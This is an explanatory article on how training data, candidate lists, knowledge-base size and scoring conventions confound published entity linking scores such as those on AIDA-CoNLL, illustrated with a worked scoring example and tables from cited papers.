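# Comparing NLP systems fairly: training data, knowledge bases, candidate lists and standardised benchmarks

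## What entity linking is and what a score on it measures

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science concerned with software that handles human language. Researchers compare NLP systems mainly through benchmarks, in which they run their systems on the same test texts, count the correct answers and publish a score. A higher score is a sign of a better method only if the systems are otherwise alike, and published systems often differ in the data they learned from, the answers they can choose from and the help they receive.

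Entity linking is a good task for studying this because researchers have measured several of these differences separately. An entity linking system finds the names in a text and connects each one to its entry in a knowledge base, a catalogue with one entry per entity (such as a person, place, team or company). The knowledge base is usually Wikipedia or its structured sister project, Wikidata. The task is difficult because names are ambiguous. *Neural entity linking* (Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a search engine that has to gather news about Michael Jordan the basketball player and leave out Michael Jordan the mathematician.

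### From a name in a text to an entry

Entity linking connects names in a text to entries in a knowledge base. *Detection, Disambiguation, Re-ranking* (Mrini, Nie and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the task with a December 1996 report on two football matches in the United Arab Emirates. The report comes from AIDA-CoNLL, a collection of Reuters stories in which human annotators marked the names and linked them to entries. Its first sentence starts "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title". "Japan" here means the national football team, so it should be linked to the team's entry. A system usually gets from the word to the entry in three steps.

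The first step is mention detection, which finds the stretches of text that name something. This sentence has three such mentions: "Japan", "Asian Cup" and "Syria". Software for this step often also gives each mention a rough type. In the corpus underlying AIDA-CoNLL, which the dataset *en conll2003 evaluation instruction format* reproduces, "Japan" and "Syria" both have the type "location". That type fits the usual meaning of the words but is misleading about what they refer to in this sentence.

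Candidate generation then cuts the knowledge base, which may hold millions of entries, down to a shortlist for each mention. The shortlist for "Japan" might contain the country, the football team, the rugby team and an English pop group. This saves a great deal of computation, but it risks losing the right entry before the system has considered the context. Sevgili and colleagues give the example of "Big Blue", a nickname for IBM. Matching the nickname against the names of entries produced five candidates, including a trail and a cave crayfish, but not IBM, so no method could pick the right entry from that list.

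In disambiguation, the system chooses one of the candidates by comparing them with the surrounding words ("title", "win", "championship match") and, in many designs, with the other names in the text. If "Asian Cup" is a football tournament, "Japan" is probably a football team. The entry that the annotators chose is called the gold entity, and the system scores a point if it picks the same one. GENRE, an earlier system whose output Mrini and colleagues reproduce, correctly linked "Japan" in our sentence to the football team, but wrongly linked "China" in the next sentence to the Chinese Super League, a competition between clubs.

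"Japan" is close to the typical hard case in AIDA-CoNLL. Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023), in *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, found that 44% of the articles in its test set are about sport. Ling, Singh and Weld (2015), in *Design Challenges for Entity Linking*, examined 30 errors that their own system had made on the test set. In 60% of them, the system had linked a name to the thing it literally names when the text meant something associated with that thing. For example, it linked "South Africa" to the country in a report about the rugby union team.

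Entity disambiguation means choosing the right knowledge base entry for a mention when the test marks where the mention is in the text. Entity linking means finding the mentions and then disambiguating them, and researchers call it end-to-end when one system does both. Sevgili and colleagues note that most papers with "entity linking" in the title deal only with disambiguation. This difference affects the scores below.

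### What a system learns from and what it can answer

A system learns the task from a training set, which is text labelled with the right answers. Wikipedia supplies most of this text free. When an editor links the word "Japan" to the football team's page, for instance, the link serves as a labelled example. In *Empirical Evaluation of Pretraining Strategies for Supervised Entity Linking*, Févry, FitzGerald and colleagues (2020) split the English Wikipedia into 17.5 million passages containing over 17 million such examples. Many developers then fine-tune the trained model, which means training it further on data for one task or domain.

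The test set must consist of texts that the system did not train on. The most used English test set is the test part of AIDA-CoNLL, known as AIDA-B or testb, which has 231 articles. Ling and colleagues count 5,616 mentions in it, of which 1,131 have no entry in the knowledge base, leaving 4,485 that a system can link correctly. AIDA-CoNLL also has a training part, with 942 articles and 18,540 linked mentions. *Cheap and easy entity evaluation* (Hachey, Nothman and Radford, 2014) dates the training and development stories to the last ten days of August 1996 and the test stories to 6 and 7 December. So a system fine-tuned on the AIDA training articles has learned from the same agency's prose, written three months earlier and very likely about many of the same teams and politicians.

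A system's entity vocabulary is the set of entries it can output, which is often smaller than the knowledge base. Févry and colleagues included every concept with a page in the English Wikipedia, about 5.7 million entries, while other developers have used a few hundred thousand or fewer.

To judge whether a score is high, one needs to know what a system would get without reading the context. The most-frequent-sense baseline measures this by answering each mention with the entry that the same string most often refers to elsewhere. For "Japan", it would presumably always choose the country. Milich and Akbik (2023) found that this baseline gets 63.5% of AIDA-B right in *ZELDA*, a benchmark that fixes the training data, vocabulary and candidate lists for all systems. They also calculated the recall ceiling of their candidate lists, which is the share of mentions whose gold entity is on the list.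 On AIDA-B it is 91.1%, so a system limited to those lists cannot reach 92%, and one that scores 63% does no better than a baseline that ignores context.

### Scoring ten mentions

The usual score is simple to calculate, but there are a few points where two careful people can get different numbers from the same output. The example below uses the first ten mentions in the football report and assumes that the reporter named in the byline has no entry in the knowledge base. The system and its answers are invented.

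| Mention | Gold entity | System's link | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan (headline) | Japan's football team | Japan, the country | wrong |
| China (headline) | China's football team | China's football team | right |
| Nadim Ladki (byline) | no entry | another person's entry | outside the in-KB score |
| Al-Ain | the city | none | missed |
| United Arab Emirates | the country | the country | right |
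| Japan | Japan's football team | Japan's football team | right |
| Asian Cup | the tournament | none | missed |
| Syria | Syria's football team | Syria's football team | right |
| China | China's football team | China's football team | right |
| Uzbekistan | Uzbekistan's football team | Uzbekistan's football team | right |
| "Soccer" (headline label) | not a mention | association football | spurious |

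"In-KB" means that only mentions whose gold entity is in the knowledge base count. That removes the reporter and leaves nine. Precision is the share of the system's links that are right. The system made eight links that count (six right, one wrong, one spurious), so precision is 6/8, or 75%. Recall is the share of gold mentions that the system linked correctly, here 6/9, or 66.7%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

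F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.667 / (0.75 + 0.667) = 70.6%

"Micro" means pooling the mentions from all articles before calculating the score, so an article with forty mentions counts forty times as much as an article with one. Macro-averaging instead computes a score for each article and takes the mean. In-KB micro-F1 is the usual metric for entity linking, and *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as standard.

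Suppose the test supplies the positions of the mentions, so the system only has to disambiguate them. The spurious link on "Soccer" disappears, and the system must also answer for "Al-Ain" and "Asian Cup". If it gets both right, it has eight correct answers out of nine, or 88.9%. Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are all equal here because the system gives exactly one answer per mention, so papers on disambiguation use the terms almost interchangeably. The system's score is 18 points higher than before, although it is no better at telling teams from countries. Real results show a similar gap. Févry and colleagues report an F1 of 76.7 on AIDA-B for their end-to-end system and an accuracy of up to 96.7 for disambiguation, although the end-to-end system also had to work without a candidate list.

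The score also depends on whether the link for the reporter in the byline is counted. The invented system linked him to somebody else, an error that would matter to a newspaper archive. If that link counts, there are nine links instead of eight, precision drops to 6/9 and F1 to 66.7%. Hachey and colleagues measured this effect on a real system called Schwa. Its F1 was 72.5 when they scored everything it had linked, and 79.0 when they kept only the mentions that the annotators had been able to link. Recall was 78.3 both times, but precision rose from 67.5 to 79.7 because the links on unlinkable names no longer counted as mistakes.

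### What a gap between two scores measures

A published score therefore depends on the training data, the entity vocabulary, the candidate list and the scoring rules, as well as the method. Statisticians call a factor other than the method a confounder if it differs between two systems and affects their scores. If system A scores two points more than system B but also learned from more data, the gap is the joint effect of method and data, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate them. The higher score identifies the better method only if everything else is equal.

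How large are the confounders next to the differences that researchers publish papers about? A system called LUKE allows a fairly clean answer. Yamada, Washio and colleagues (2022), in *Global Entity Disambiguation with BERT*, built it on BERT, a language model from Google. They hid some of the linked entities in Wikipedia passages and trained the model to fill them in from the words and the other entities around them. At test time LUKE first settles the mention on which it is most confident, then uses that answer as context for the remaining ones. (This helps when a report mentions a rugby player who shares his name with another rugby player, since the teammates give him away.)

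Milich and Akbik list together four AIDA-B scores that LUKE's developers published. Two were obtained with a 2017 candidate list by Ganea and Hofmann, and two with a 2015 list by Pershina and colleagues. For each list, one score is for LUKE trained on Wikipedia alone and the other is for LUKE trained on Wikipedia and the AIDA training articles.

| Candidate list | Wikipedia only | With AIDA training data | Gain from the data |
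| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ganea and Hofmann | 92.4 | 95.0 | 2.6 |
| Pershina and colleagues | 94.6 | 97.1 | 2.5 |
| Gain from the list | 2.2 | 2.1 | |

All four cells use the same method, Wikipedia data, vocabulary and test set. Reading down a column gives the effect of the list, about two points, and reading along a row gives the effect of the extra data, about two and a half. The two effects hardly interact, so they add up to 4.7 points between the worst cell and the best. Wrong answers fall from roughly 340 to 130 out of 4,485 mentions, a drop of more than half with no change to how LUKE works.

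The developers' own tests help show how much a change of method alone improves the score. A 2019 version of the work, *Global Entity Disambiguation with Pretrained Contextualized Embeddings of Words and Entities* (Yamada, Washio and colleagues), compared the full system with a variant that decides every mention independently, without using its earlier answers, while keeping the candidate list, data and vocabulary fixed. The full system was ahead by 1.6 points without the AIDA training data (92.4 against 90.8) and by about half a point with it (95.0 against 94.5). The step-by-step procedure, one of the paper's main ideas, does seem to work, but it raises the score less than swapping the candidate list does.

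The system of Févry and colleagues is much simpler than LUKE. It turns each mention and each of the 5.7 million entries into a list of numbers, then picks the candidate whose numbers best match the mention's. It has no special procedure for using one answer to decide the next. Its best score on AIDA-B is 96.7 and LUKE's is 97.1, a difference of about 18 mentions.

Both figures involve AIDA training data and the Pershina list, so two of the confounders are at least roughly under control, but others are not. LUKE's developers drew its vocabulary of 128,040 entries from the candidates in the datasets they tested it on, while the simpler system's vocabulary has 5.7 million entries. Févry and colleagues trained on more Wikipedia text (17.5 million passages against about 10 million), added the article's headline and opening sentences to each passage they tested on, and supplemented the Pershina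 list with material they did not release. Some of these differences probably favour LUKE and others the simpler system, so the real advantage of LUKE's method could be bigger than 0.4, zero or negative. Milich and Akbik use the same pair as an example and conclude that one cannot tell whether the algorithm or the training setup produced the difference.

With an older list, by Hoffart and colleagues, the simpler system scores 92.5. LUKE scores 95.0 with the Ganea and Hofmann list, so its lead becomes 2.5 points instead of 0.4. This comparison is unfair because the two systems choose from different lists, and the table above shows that the list alone can change a score by two points.

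For somebody who only wants the names in Reuters stories linked correctly, a system that scores 97.1 is better than one that scores 96.7, whatever produced the difference, provided that both scores follow the same rules and that the candidate list and training articles come with the system. It is fair to read a score as a ranking of complete packages on one kind of text. But papers generally use the score to argue for an idea, such as a new architecture or training objective, and other researchers then build on the idea without the package.

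The problem gets worse when the two numbers come from different years. In *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters, far larger than BERT, to score candidates, and it reached 86.9 on AIDA-B. That is about ten points below LUKE's 97.1 from 2022, but they used ZELDA's training data and candidate lists, and those lists have a recall ceiling of 91.1, so no system in their experiment could have reached 97.1. A more sensible comparison is with the 81.2 that LUKE scored when Milich and Akbik retrained it under ZELDA's conditions, with a smaller version of BERT.

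### An old complaint

Researchers have long known about this. In 2014 Hachey and colleagues wrote that the many variants of the task and its evaluation made it "very difficult to synthesise a clear picture of the state of the art". In response, they published a shared scoring tool and the output of several systems, so that others could rescore the output under the rules they preferred.

A year later Ling and colleagues gave three reasons for the confusion. First, researchers had no agreed definition of the problem. For example, they disagreed on whether "Moscow" in a sentence about policy should link to the city or to the Russian government. Second, they rarely tested on the same data. Nine datasets, in three families, were in common use, and in a sample of a dozen or so papers no system had results from all three families. Third, when researchers compared two complete systems, it was seldom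 clear which component was responsible for the difference in their results.

To examine the components separately, they built a deliberately simple system from separable parts and ran it on all nine datasets against two of the strongest systems then available, Wikifier and AIDA (the latter from the group that made the AIDA-CoNLL data). The simple system averaged 79.0, Wikifier 79.6 and AIDA 72.2. Looking up each name in a large table of web links and taking the most frequent entry, ignoring context, averaged 75.0, higher than AIDA. The order was quite different on the AIDA-CoNLL test set, where AIDA came first with 74.8, followed by Wikifier at 69.8, the simple system at 67.5 and the lookup table at 62.4. Of the three full systems, only AIDA had been trained on AIDA-CoNLL articles.

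## How differences in training data change the score

The AIDA system's lead on the AIDA-CoNLL test set fits the idea that systems do best on text that resembles their training text. But this is weak evidence, because AIDA and its rivals also differed in almost everything else. Experiments that train the same system on different data provide better evidence, but there are few of them, and some change several things at once.

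### From links to labelled examples

Gillick, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) turned Wikipedia links into training examples in *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval*. They used the visible words of each link as the mention, the target page as the gold entity and the surrounding text as the context. They got 112.7 million labelled mentions and 5.7 million entities from the English Wikipedia of October 2018. More than a million of those entities had no examples, so the system could recognise them only from their title, first paragraph and categories.

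A link supplies the right answer, but a system that is learning to choose also needs wrong answers, and its developers decide where to get them. Gillick and colleagues first used random entities for these. They were too easy, since comparing the mention with the page title is usually enough to rule them out. The team then found entities that the partly trained system ranked above the right answer, and trained it further on those. Two groups can therefore start from the same links and still train on quite different material.

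Groups also keep very different numbers of links. Févry and colleagues got their 17 million examples from a copy of Wikipedia only six months newer, and Yamada and colleagues used 11 million for LUKE, from a copy dated between the two. LUKE's number is presumably low because of its small vocabulary, but it still had about 86 examples per entity, against about three for Févry's system. The number of examples per entity matters for rare names. In *Bootleg*, Orr, Leszczynski and colleagues (2020) built their own version of Févry's system and found that it needed roughly 100 training examples of an entity to reach an F1 of 60.

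Before training, developers cut the articles into snippets. The table compares LUKE and Févry's system with Bootleg, GENRE and two training sets from Broscheit's *Investigating Entity Knowledge in BERT with Simple Neural End-To-End Entity Linking* (2020). In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020), De Cao, Izacard and colleagues trained GENRE to write out the title of the right entry. A token is a word or part of one, and a weak label is one that a rule adds without a human check.

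| Training set | Snippets | Length of a snippet | Labelled mentions per snippet | Weak labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Févry's system | 17.5 million | 1,000 characters | any number | no |
| LUKE | about 10 million | up to 512 words | any number | no |
| GENRE | 9 million | about 100 tokens | one | no |
| Broscheit, larger set | 8.8 million | 110 tokens | any number | yes |
| Bootleg | 5.7 million | one sentence | any number | yes |
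| Broscheit, smaller set | 2.4 million | 250 tokens | any number | yes |

The number of snippets is a poor measure of how much a system has to learn from. Milich and Akbik, who survey training setups of up to about 20 million snippets, point out that snippets with many labelled mentions could provide far more training signal than snippets with one. The difference in practice depends on how densely the text is labelled. Févry's snippets can hold any number of labels but average about one, the same as GENRE's. By contrast, Ayoola, Tyagi and colleagues (2022), in *ReFinED*, trained their system on roughly 100 million labelled mentions in chunks of 300 tokens. They reached that number partly by adding labels that Wikipedia's editors had not supplied.

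### Filling in the missing links

Wikipedia's editors usually link a name only where it first appears in an article. Orr and colleagues estimate that 68% of the named entities in Wikipedia's text have no label. They counted unlinked proper nouns, as well as unlinked pronouns and known aliases for a page's own subject. The count includes pronouns, so the share for names alone is probably lower.

An unlinked name in the training data gives a system that only disambiguates one less example to learn from. It can harm an end-to-end system, which also learns to detect mentions, because an unlinked second "Japan" in an article looks like a word that is not a mention.

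Orr and colleagues added weak labels with two rules. One links pronouns on a person's page to that person if the gender matches, and the other links known alternative names of the page's subject to that subject. Together, the rules multiplied the number of labels by 1.7. If 32% of mentions had labels before, about 54% had them afterwards, leaving nearly half unlabelled.

Ayoola and colleagues used a different rule, matching words in an article to the article's own title. Broscheit labelled every string that serves as a link anywhere in the data with all its possible entities, weighted by how often the string links to each. Under this rule, an unlinked "Japan" would count mostly as the country and slightly as the football team, whatever the sentence is about, so the system learns something close to the most-frequent-sense baseline.

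Orr and colleagues tested whether weak labels help by training Bootleg with and without them on a 520,000-sentence subset of Wikipedia. They scored both versions only on real links.

| How often the entity occurs in training | Test mentions | F1 without weak labels | F1 with weak labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 3,146 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| 1 to 10 times | 11,541 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| 11 to 1,000 times | 36,904 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
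| All entities | 96,237 | 93.3 | 92.8 |

The paper's introduction cites the gain of 2.6 points on unseen entities, which is about 80 mentions. Over the whole test set, the weak labels lowered the score by half a point, or about 480 mentions. Orr and colleagues suggest that popular entities already have enough clean links, so the noisy ones only add conflicting signals. They also found a more specific cause, which is that with weak labels, sentences much more often contain several entities of the same type, and the system starts to rely on this. Among its errors on entities seen 11 to 1,000 times, the share in which it had wrongly assumed matching types rose from 5% to 14%.

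Whether weak labels raise or lower a score depends on how many rare entities the test set contains. I would not assume the half-point difference applies to other systems, because their rules differ and it comes from a single comparison on a small dataset.

### Less data and a higher score

Broscheit is the usual reference for the effect of data size, but the experiments don't isolate that effect. The system is BERT with an added output layer that assigns an entity, or none, to every token, without a candidate list. Trained on 8.8 million snippets and then fine-tuned on AIDA, it disambiguated 78.8% of the AIDA-B mentions correctly. In a follow-up study with 2.4 million snippets and the same fine-tuning, it got 87.9%, but Broscheit had also changed several settings to try to improve the score.

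| | Larger set | Smaller set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snippets | 8.8 million | 2.4 million |
| Length | 110 tokens | 250 tokens |
| Which snippets stay | those with one infrequent or three frequent entities | those with any linked entity, at most 500 per entity |
| Entity vocabulary | 700,000 | 500,000, plus about 1,000 from AIDA |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 4 | 14 |
| Training time | about 20 days | about 40 days |
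| AIDA-B, BERT frozen on Wikipedia | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| AIDA-B, BERT trained on Wikipedia | 78.8 | 87.9 |

The system with "less data" trained on fewer different texts but processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion compared with about 3.9 billion for the other system (number of snippets × snippet length × epochs). It also trained for about twice as long.

Broscheit conjectures that the cap of 500 snippets per entity mattered most, because it shifted the training towards less frequent entities and allowed more epochs. With BERT frozen, only the output layer learned from Wikipedia, and the two settings scored the same. The nine-point gap appears only when BERT is trained too, for 2.5 epochs in one setting and 11 in the other, so I think the length of training explains much of it. But longer snippets might help only when BERT can adapt to them, so the cap, the number of epochs and the snippet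 length all remain possible causes.

The size of the gap depends on the task. It is half as large when the same two systems also have to find the mentions, with F1 scores of 74.8 and 79.3.

To measure the effect of data size, one would keep the vocabulary, the snippet length and the total amount of training constant and vary only the number of different snippets. Broscheit did not do this, and Milich and Akbik found few ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a system) on training data in earlier work.

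### Differences that fine-tuning hides

Févry and colleagues ran ablations on how to use the Wikipedia data, but not on how much of it to use. They changed one choice at a time and measured accuracy on AIDA's development articles with the Pershina candidate list, before and after fine-tuning on AIDA.

| Setup | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard setup | 92.2 | 96.9 |
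| Wrong answers with similar names, or random | 88.0 | 96.9 |
| Wrong answers from the same page, or random | 83.4 | 96.9 |
| Random wrong answers only | 85.3 | 97.2 |
| No noise in the training text | 88.1 | 96.1 |
| Sentence alone, without headline and opening | 85.5 | 96.2 |

The standard setup takes wrong answers from all three sources. "Noise" means selecting 15% of the tokens and hiding or replacing most of them, which may help the system cope with unfamiliar forms of a name. Before fine-tuning, these choices change the score by four to nine points, more than most new methods gain. After fine-tuning, all six scores are within 1.1 points of each other.

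Févry and colleagues think that AIDA has enough training articles for every variant to get close to the highest score the dataset allows. If so, a fine-tuned AIDA score is a poor measure of the quality of the Wikipedia training. The Wikipedia training as a whole still matters, since the system reached only 88.4 without it.

The same choices have different effects on TAC-KBP 2010, which has about 1,000 training mentions. Févry and colleagues used no candidate list on this dataset, and the standard way of choosing wrong answers scored lowest of the four, at 91.4 after fine-tuning, while random wrong answers scored 94.9. With a candidate list, the system must distinguish entities with similar names, so training on similar names helps. Without one, it must choose from the whole knowledge base, and training on random entities works better. A developer who tuned the training data on AIDA would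 have made the wrong choice for TAC-KBP.

### Training on articles from the test corpus

The largest well-measured effect comes from AIDA's own training articles. Three groups tested their systems with and without this training data, on AIDA-B and the same five other test sets: MSNBC and AQUAINT (both news articles), ACE2004, WNED-CWEB (web pages) and WNED-WIKI (Wikipedia articles). The averages for GENRE and ReFinED below are calculated from the published scores, and the LUKE row uses the 2019 version.

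| System | AIDA-B, Wikipedia only | AIDA-B, with AIDA articles | Other five, Wikipedia only | Other five, with AIDA articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LUKE | 92.4 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| GENRE | 89.3 | 93.3 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| ReFinED | 87.5 | 93.9 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

Fine-tuning adds between 2.6 and 6.4 points on AIDA-B but nothing on average on other datasets. Ayoola and colleagues attribute their gain to peculiarities of AIDA-B, such as cricket score tables. These tables have names and numbers but hardly any sentences, so a system trained on a few of them with the right answers has an advantage.

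Fine-tuning a system to one domain can lower or raise its scores on other test sets. Milich and Akbik write that it degrades performance on other datasets, and LUKE did get worse on all five, losing 2.2 points on MSNBC. But GENRE lost about a point each on AQUAINT and ACE2004 and gained about as much on MSNBC and WNED-CWEB, while ReFinED got worse on four sets and better on WNED-CWEB. Some of these changes amount to very few answers. ACE2004 has 257 mentions, so one point is two or three answers.

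Fine-tuning can also change which system looks better. GENRE beats ReFinED on AIDA-B by 1.8 points when both are trained only on Wikipedia data, but ReFinED leads by 0.6 when both are fine-tuned on the AIDA articles. Comparing the fine-tuned ReFinED with the Wikipedia-only GENRE would show ReFinED ahead by 4.6 points, mostly because of the AIDA articles.

Systems trained only on AIDA articles score about as well on AIDA-B as those trained on Wikipedia, but they do worse on the other five test sets. De Cao and colleagues trained GENRE on AIDA alone, which has only about 18,000 training mentions, and it scored 88.6 on AIDA-B, compared with 89.3 with 9 million Wikipedia examples. ReFinED scored 88.2 with the AIDA articles alone and 87.5 with its 100 million Wikipedia mentions. On the other five sets, GENRE trained only on AIDA averages 78.2, nearly ten points below the Wikipedia-only version,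 and ReFinED loses about five. A comparison on AIDA-B alone would therefore miss the advantage of training on Wikipedia over a few hundred articles from the same news agency as the test set.

Some researchers now train their systems without the AIDA articles. Xiao, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Coherent Entity Disambiguation via Modeling Topic and Categorical Dependency*, trained on Wikipedia alone and marked the scores of AIDA-trained rivals as not comparable. Their system scores 89.4 on AIDA-B, four points less than the fine-tuned GENRE, but averages 91.2 on the other five sets, compared with GENRE's 87.8. I think this is the right convention for measuring how a system handles unfamiliar text. It doesn't remove differences in the Wikipedia data, including the date of the copy.

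### Testing on Wikipedia after training on Wikipedia

Papers usually count WNED-WIKI as a test on unfamiliar text. De Cao and colleagues note that this is doubtful, since all the systems they compare trained on part of Wikipedia. An ablation by Ayoola and colleagues gives an idea of how much Wikipedia training helps. Without it, the fine-tuned ReFinED drops by 12.9 points on WNED-WIKI (from 87.4 to 74.5) and by 0.2 to 4.3 points on the other four test sets of unfamiliar text. The pattern is less clear for GENRE, which loses 15.7 points on WNED-WIKI but also 12.8 on AQUAINT, a set of news texts.

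There are two possible reasons for the large drop on WNED-WIKI. One is that Wikipedia articles resemble each other in style and in what editors choose to link, so training on some helps with others. That advantage is legitimate, but it will not carry over to tweets or court records. The other is that the training copy contains the test articles themselves, including the links that serve as gold answers. The system could then repeat memorised answers, a small-scale version of the contamination problem with large language models. The ablations remove all of Wikipedia at once, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Doing so would require removing only the test articles and retraining.

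Developers who test on Wikipedia can avoid the second problem by holding out whole pages, so that all sentences from a page go into the same part of the data. Orr and colleagues did this in their main Wikipedia experiments. For the model they ran on the standard benchmarks, they split by sentence instead, so that it could learn from as much of Wikipedia as possible. Splitting by sentence does no harm on a news benchmark, but it would not be safe for a test set made from Wikipedia pages.

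In *Entity Disambiguation via Fusion Entity Decoding*, Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared their system, FusionED, with GENRE and LUKE on ZELDA. They used only the benchmark's training set and added no weak labels or further information from Wikipedia, because they consider comparisons with additional signals unfair. This gives every system the same exposure to Wikipedia but does not remove it, since ZELDA's training set consists of Wikipedia paragraphs. The scores on WNED-WIKI (89.0 for FusionED and 88.4 for GENRE) can therefore be compared fairly, but they probably overstate how good both systems are.

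### The pretrained model underneath

Most of these systems start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. LUKE uses the large version of BERT and Broscheit uses the smaller one. GENRE uses BART, ReFinED uses RoBERTa and FusionED uses FLAN-T5. Févry's system starts from random values. The text those language models were trained on is also training data, but Milich and Akbik's table of training setups has no column for it.

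It is hard to say how much the entity knowledge already in BERT contributes, though Broscheit tried to measure it. BERT got 52.8% of AIDA-B right when fine-tuned on AIDA alone. The score rose to 68.6% when Broscheit first trained only the output layer on Wikipedia, keeping BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned on AIDA. Broscheit attributes the difference to knowledge already in BERT. I think this overstates its contribution, because the version without Wikipedia training cannot output any entity missing from AIDA's training articles, so part of the gain must come from the wider choice of answers.

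Févry and colleagues' end-to-end system scored 2.6 points less than Broscheit's, which they attribute partly to BERT's much larger training text. In disambiguation, though, their system came within half a point of LUKE without any pretrained model. Adding BERT's training task, predicting hidden words, brought no improvement. I suspect the underlying model matters less when a system has a good candidate list and AIDA articles to learn from.

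One direct way to test the effect of extra training text is to give the competing model the same text. *LUKE* (2020), which introduced a general-purpose language model with the same name as the linking system, includes such a test on named-entity recognition, the task of finding names and classifying them by type. The developers trained RoBERTa further on their own Wikipedia corpus, and its F1 rose from 92.4 to 92.5. LUKE scored 94.3, so the additional text alone does not explain its lead on that task.

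The comparison between FusionED and GENRE would benefit from the same kind of check. Wang and colleagues chose a 220-million-parameter version of FLAN-T5 to roughly match the size of competing models, and FusionED beat GENRE by an average of 1.5 points across ZELDA's test sets. But FLAN-T5 was trained on different text from BART, the model underlying GENRE, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

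## How the knowledge base and entity vocabulary change the score

Two systems trained on the same text and built on the same language model can still face tasks of different difficulty if one has more entries to choose from. Milich and Akbik list published systems with vocabularies from 128,000 to 6.2 million entries. *Entity Linking in 100 Languages* (Botha, Shan and Gillick, 2020) describes a multilingual system that chooses among 20 million.

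### Fewer wrong answers to choose from

Most systems score every available entry for how well it fits the mention and output the one with the highest score. The answer is right if that entry is the gold entity. Removing entries other than the gold entity can correct a wrong answer if the top-scoring entry is among those removed, but it can't make a right answer wrong, because the gold entity still scores highest. So for a fixed system, cutting the vocabulary can only raise the evaluation score or leave it unchanged, as long as the gold entities stay in.

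A vocabulary of 6 million entries covers nearly all of the English Wikipedia, so a system linking "Japan" to the men's football team must rule out the women's team, the youth teams, the rugby team and the pop group. A vocabulary of 128,000 entries covers only about one page in fifty. A random selection of that size would leave out most of the gold entities, and the score would collapse. A vocabulary fitted to the test set keeps the gold entities and removes only wrong answers before the system processes any text.

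Rücker and Akbik (2025) measured this effect in *Evaluating Design Decisions for Dual Encoder-based Entity Disambiguation*. Their system, VERBALIZED, turns each mention and a short description of each entry into lists of numbers and picks the closest entry, without a candidate list. They trained it once on ZELDA's data, then tested it with all 821,402 entries and again with only the entries that occur as gold entities in the test set being scored.

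| Test set | Gold entities in the test set | Score with 821,402 entries | Score with the test set's own entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDA-B | 1,538 | 82.6 | 94.5 |
| WNED-CWEB | 4,467 | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| WNED-WIKI | 5,293 | 91.4 | 96.3 |
| Reddit comments | 483 | 86.2 | 95.9 |
| Overshadowed entities | 902 | 65.3 | 97.7 |
| Average of all nine sets | | 81.0 | 94.4 |

On AIDA-B the number of wrong answers falls from about 780 to 250, although the trained system is the same. The 11.9-point gain is larger than any effect of training data on AIDA-B in the previous section, except in comparisons where a system had no Wikipedia training.

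Scores rise most on the set of overshadowed entities. Each mention in this set refers to an entity that shares its name with a more popular one, as when "Michael Jordan" means the mathematician. The popular entity is rarely the gold entity for another mention in the set, so the restricted vocabulary mostly leaves it out, which removes the difficulty the set was built to test.

No real user knows in advance which entities a text will mention, and Rücker and Akbik present the restricted scores only as an extra result. LUKE's vocabulary is a milder case, because Yamada and colleagues drew it from their test sets' candidate lists, which contain wrong candidates as well as right ones. At test time LUKE chooses from at most 30 candidates per mention, and the millions of entities missing from its vocabulary would not have been on those lists. Its advantage must therefore come mainly from training,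 in which it learns to pick a hidden entity out of 128,040, each a possible answer in at least one of the tests. Févry's system had to spread its training over 5.7 million entities.

LUKE's AIDA-B score fell from 92.4 to 81.2 under ZELDA's conditions. It is unknown how much of that drop came from the change in vocabulary, because the training text, the candidate lists and the size of BERT also changed.

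### The same test with two knowledge bases

*Scalable Zero-shot Entity Linking with Dense Entity Retrieval* (Wu, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) offers a more realistic comparison. In its system, BLINK, a fast model retrieves the 100 entries whose descriptions best match the mention. A slower model then ranks them, taking the mention and each description together as input. BLINK was tested on TAC-KBP 2010, which has its own knowledge base of 818,741 entries. Wu and colleagues also ran it with 5.9 million Wikipedia entries in place of that knowledge base, and once more without fine-tuning on the test's training mentions. The table also includes the earlier system of Gillick and colleagues, who did no fine-tuning.

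| System | Entries | Fine-tuned on TAC-KBP | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gillick and colleagues | 5.7 million | no | 87.0 |
| BLINK | 5.9 million | no | 91.5 |
| BLINK | 5.9 million | yes | 92.8 |
| BLINK | 818,741 | yes | 94.5 |

BLINK scores 1.7 points lower when the knowledge base has seven times as many entries, a difference of about 17 of the 1,020 test mentions. The drop is much smaller than in the AIDA-B experiment, but even the smaller knowledge base here has hundreds of thousands of entries that are never the right answer.

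The headline scores, 94.5 and 87.0, are 7.5 points apart. The gap shrinks to 4.5 points when both systems use about the same number of entries and neither is fine-tuned. BLINK is still clearly better, but it also started from BERT, while the earlier system did not start from a pretrained language model.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Gillick and colleagues compare their system's score of 87.0 with another system's 87.3, a difference of three mentions. As far as they could determine, the other system chose from about 523,000 entries. Theirs chose from eleven times as many, which they point out put it at a disadvantage. It could well be the more useful system despite its lower score.

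The difficulty of a test depends more on the number of plausible wrong answers than on the size of the vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also tested BLINK on a dataset made from Wikia, a host of fan-written encyclopedias, where each subject has its own catalogue of 10,000 to 100,000 entries. BLINK got only 63.0% right, about 30 points less than on TAC-KBP, where it chose from all of Wikipedia. The entities in the Wikia test were all new to the system, and entries from one fictional world probably resemble each other more than random Wikipedia pages do.

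### When the right answer is not in the vocabulary

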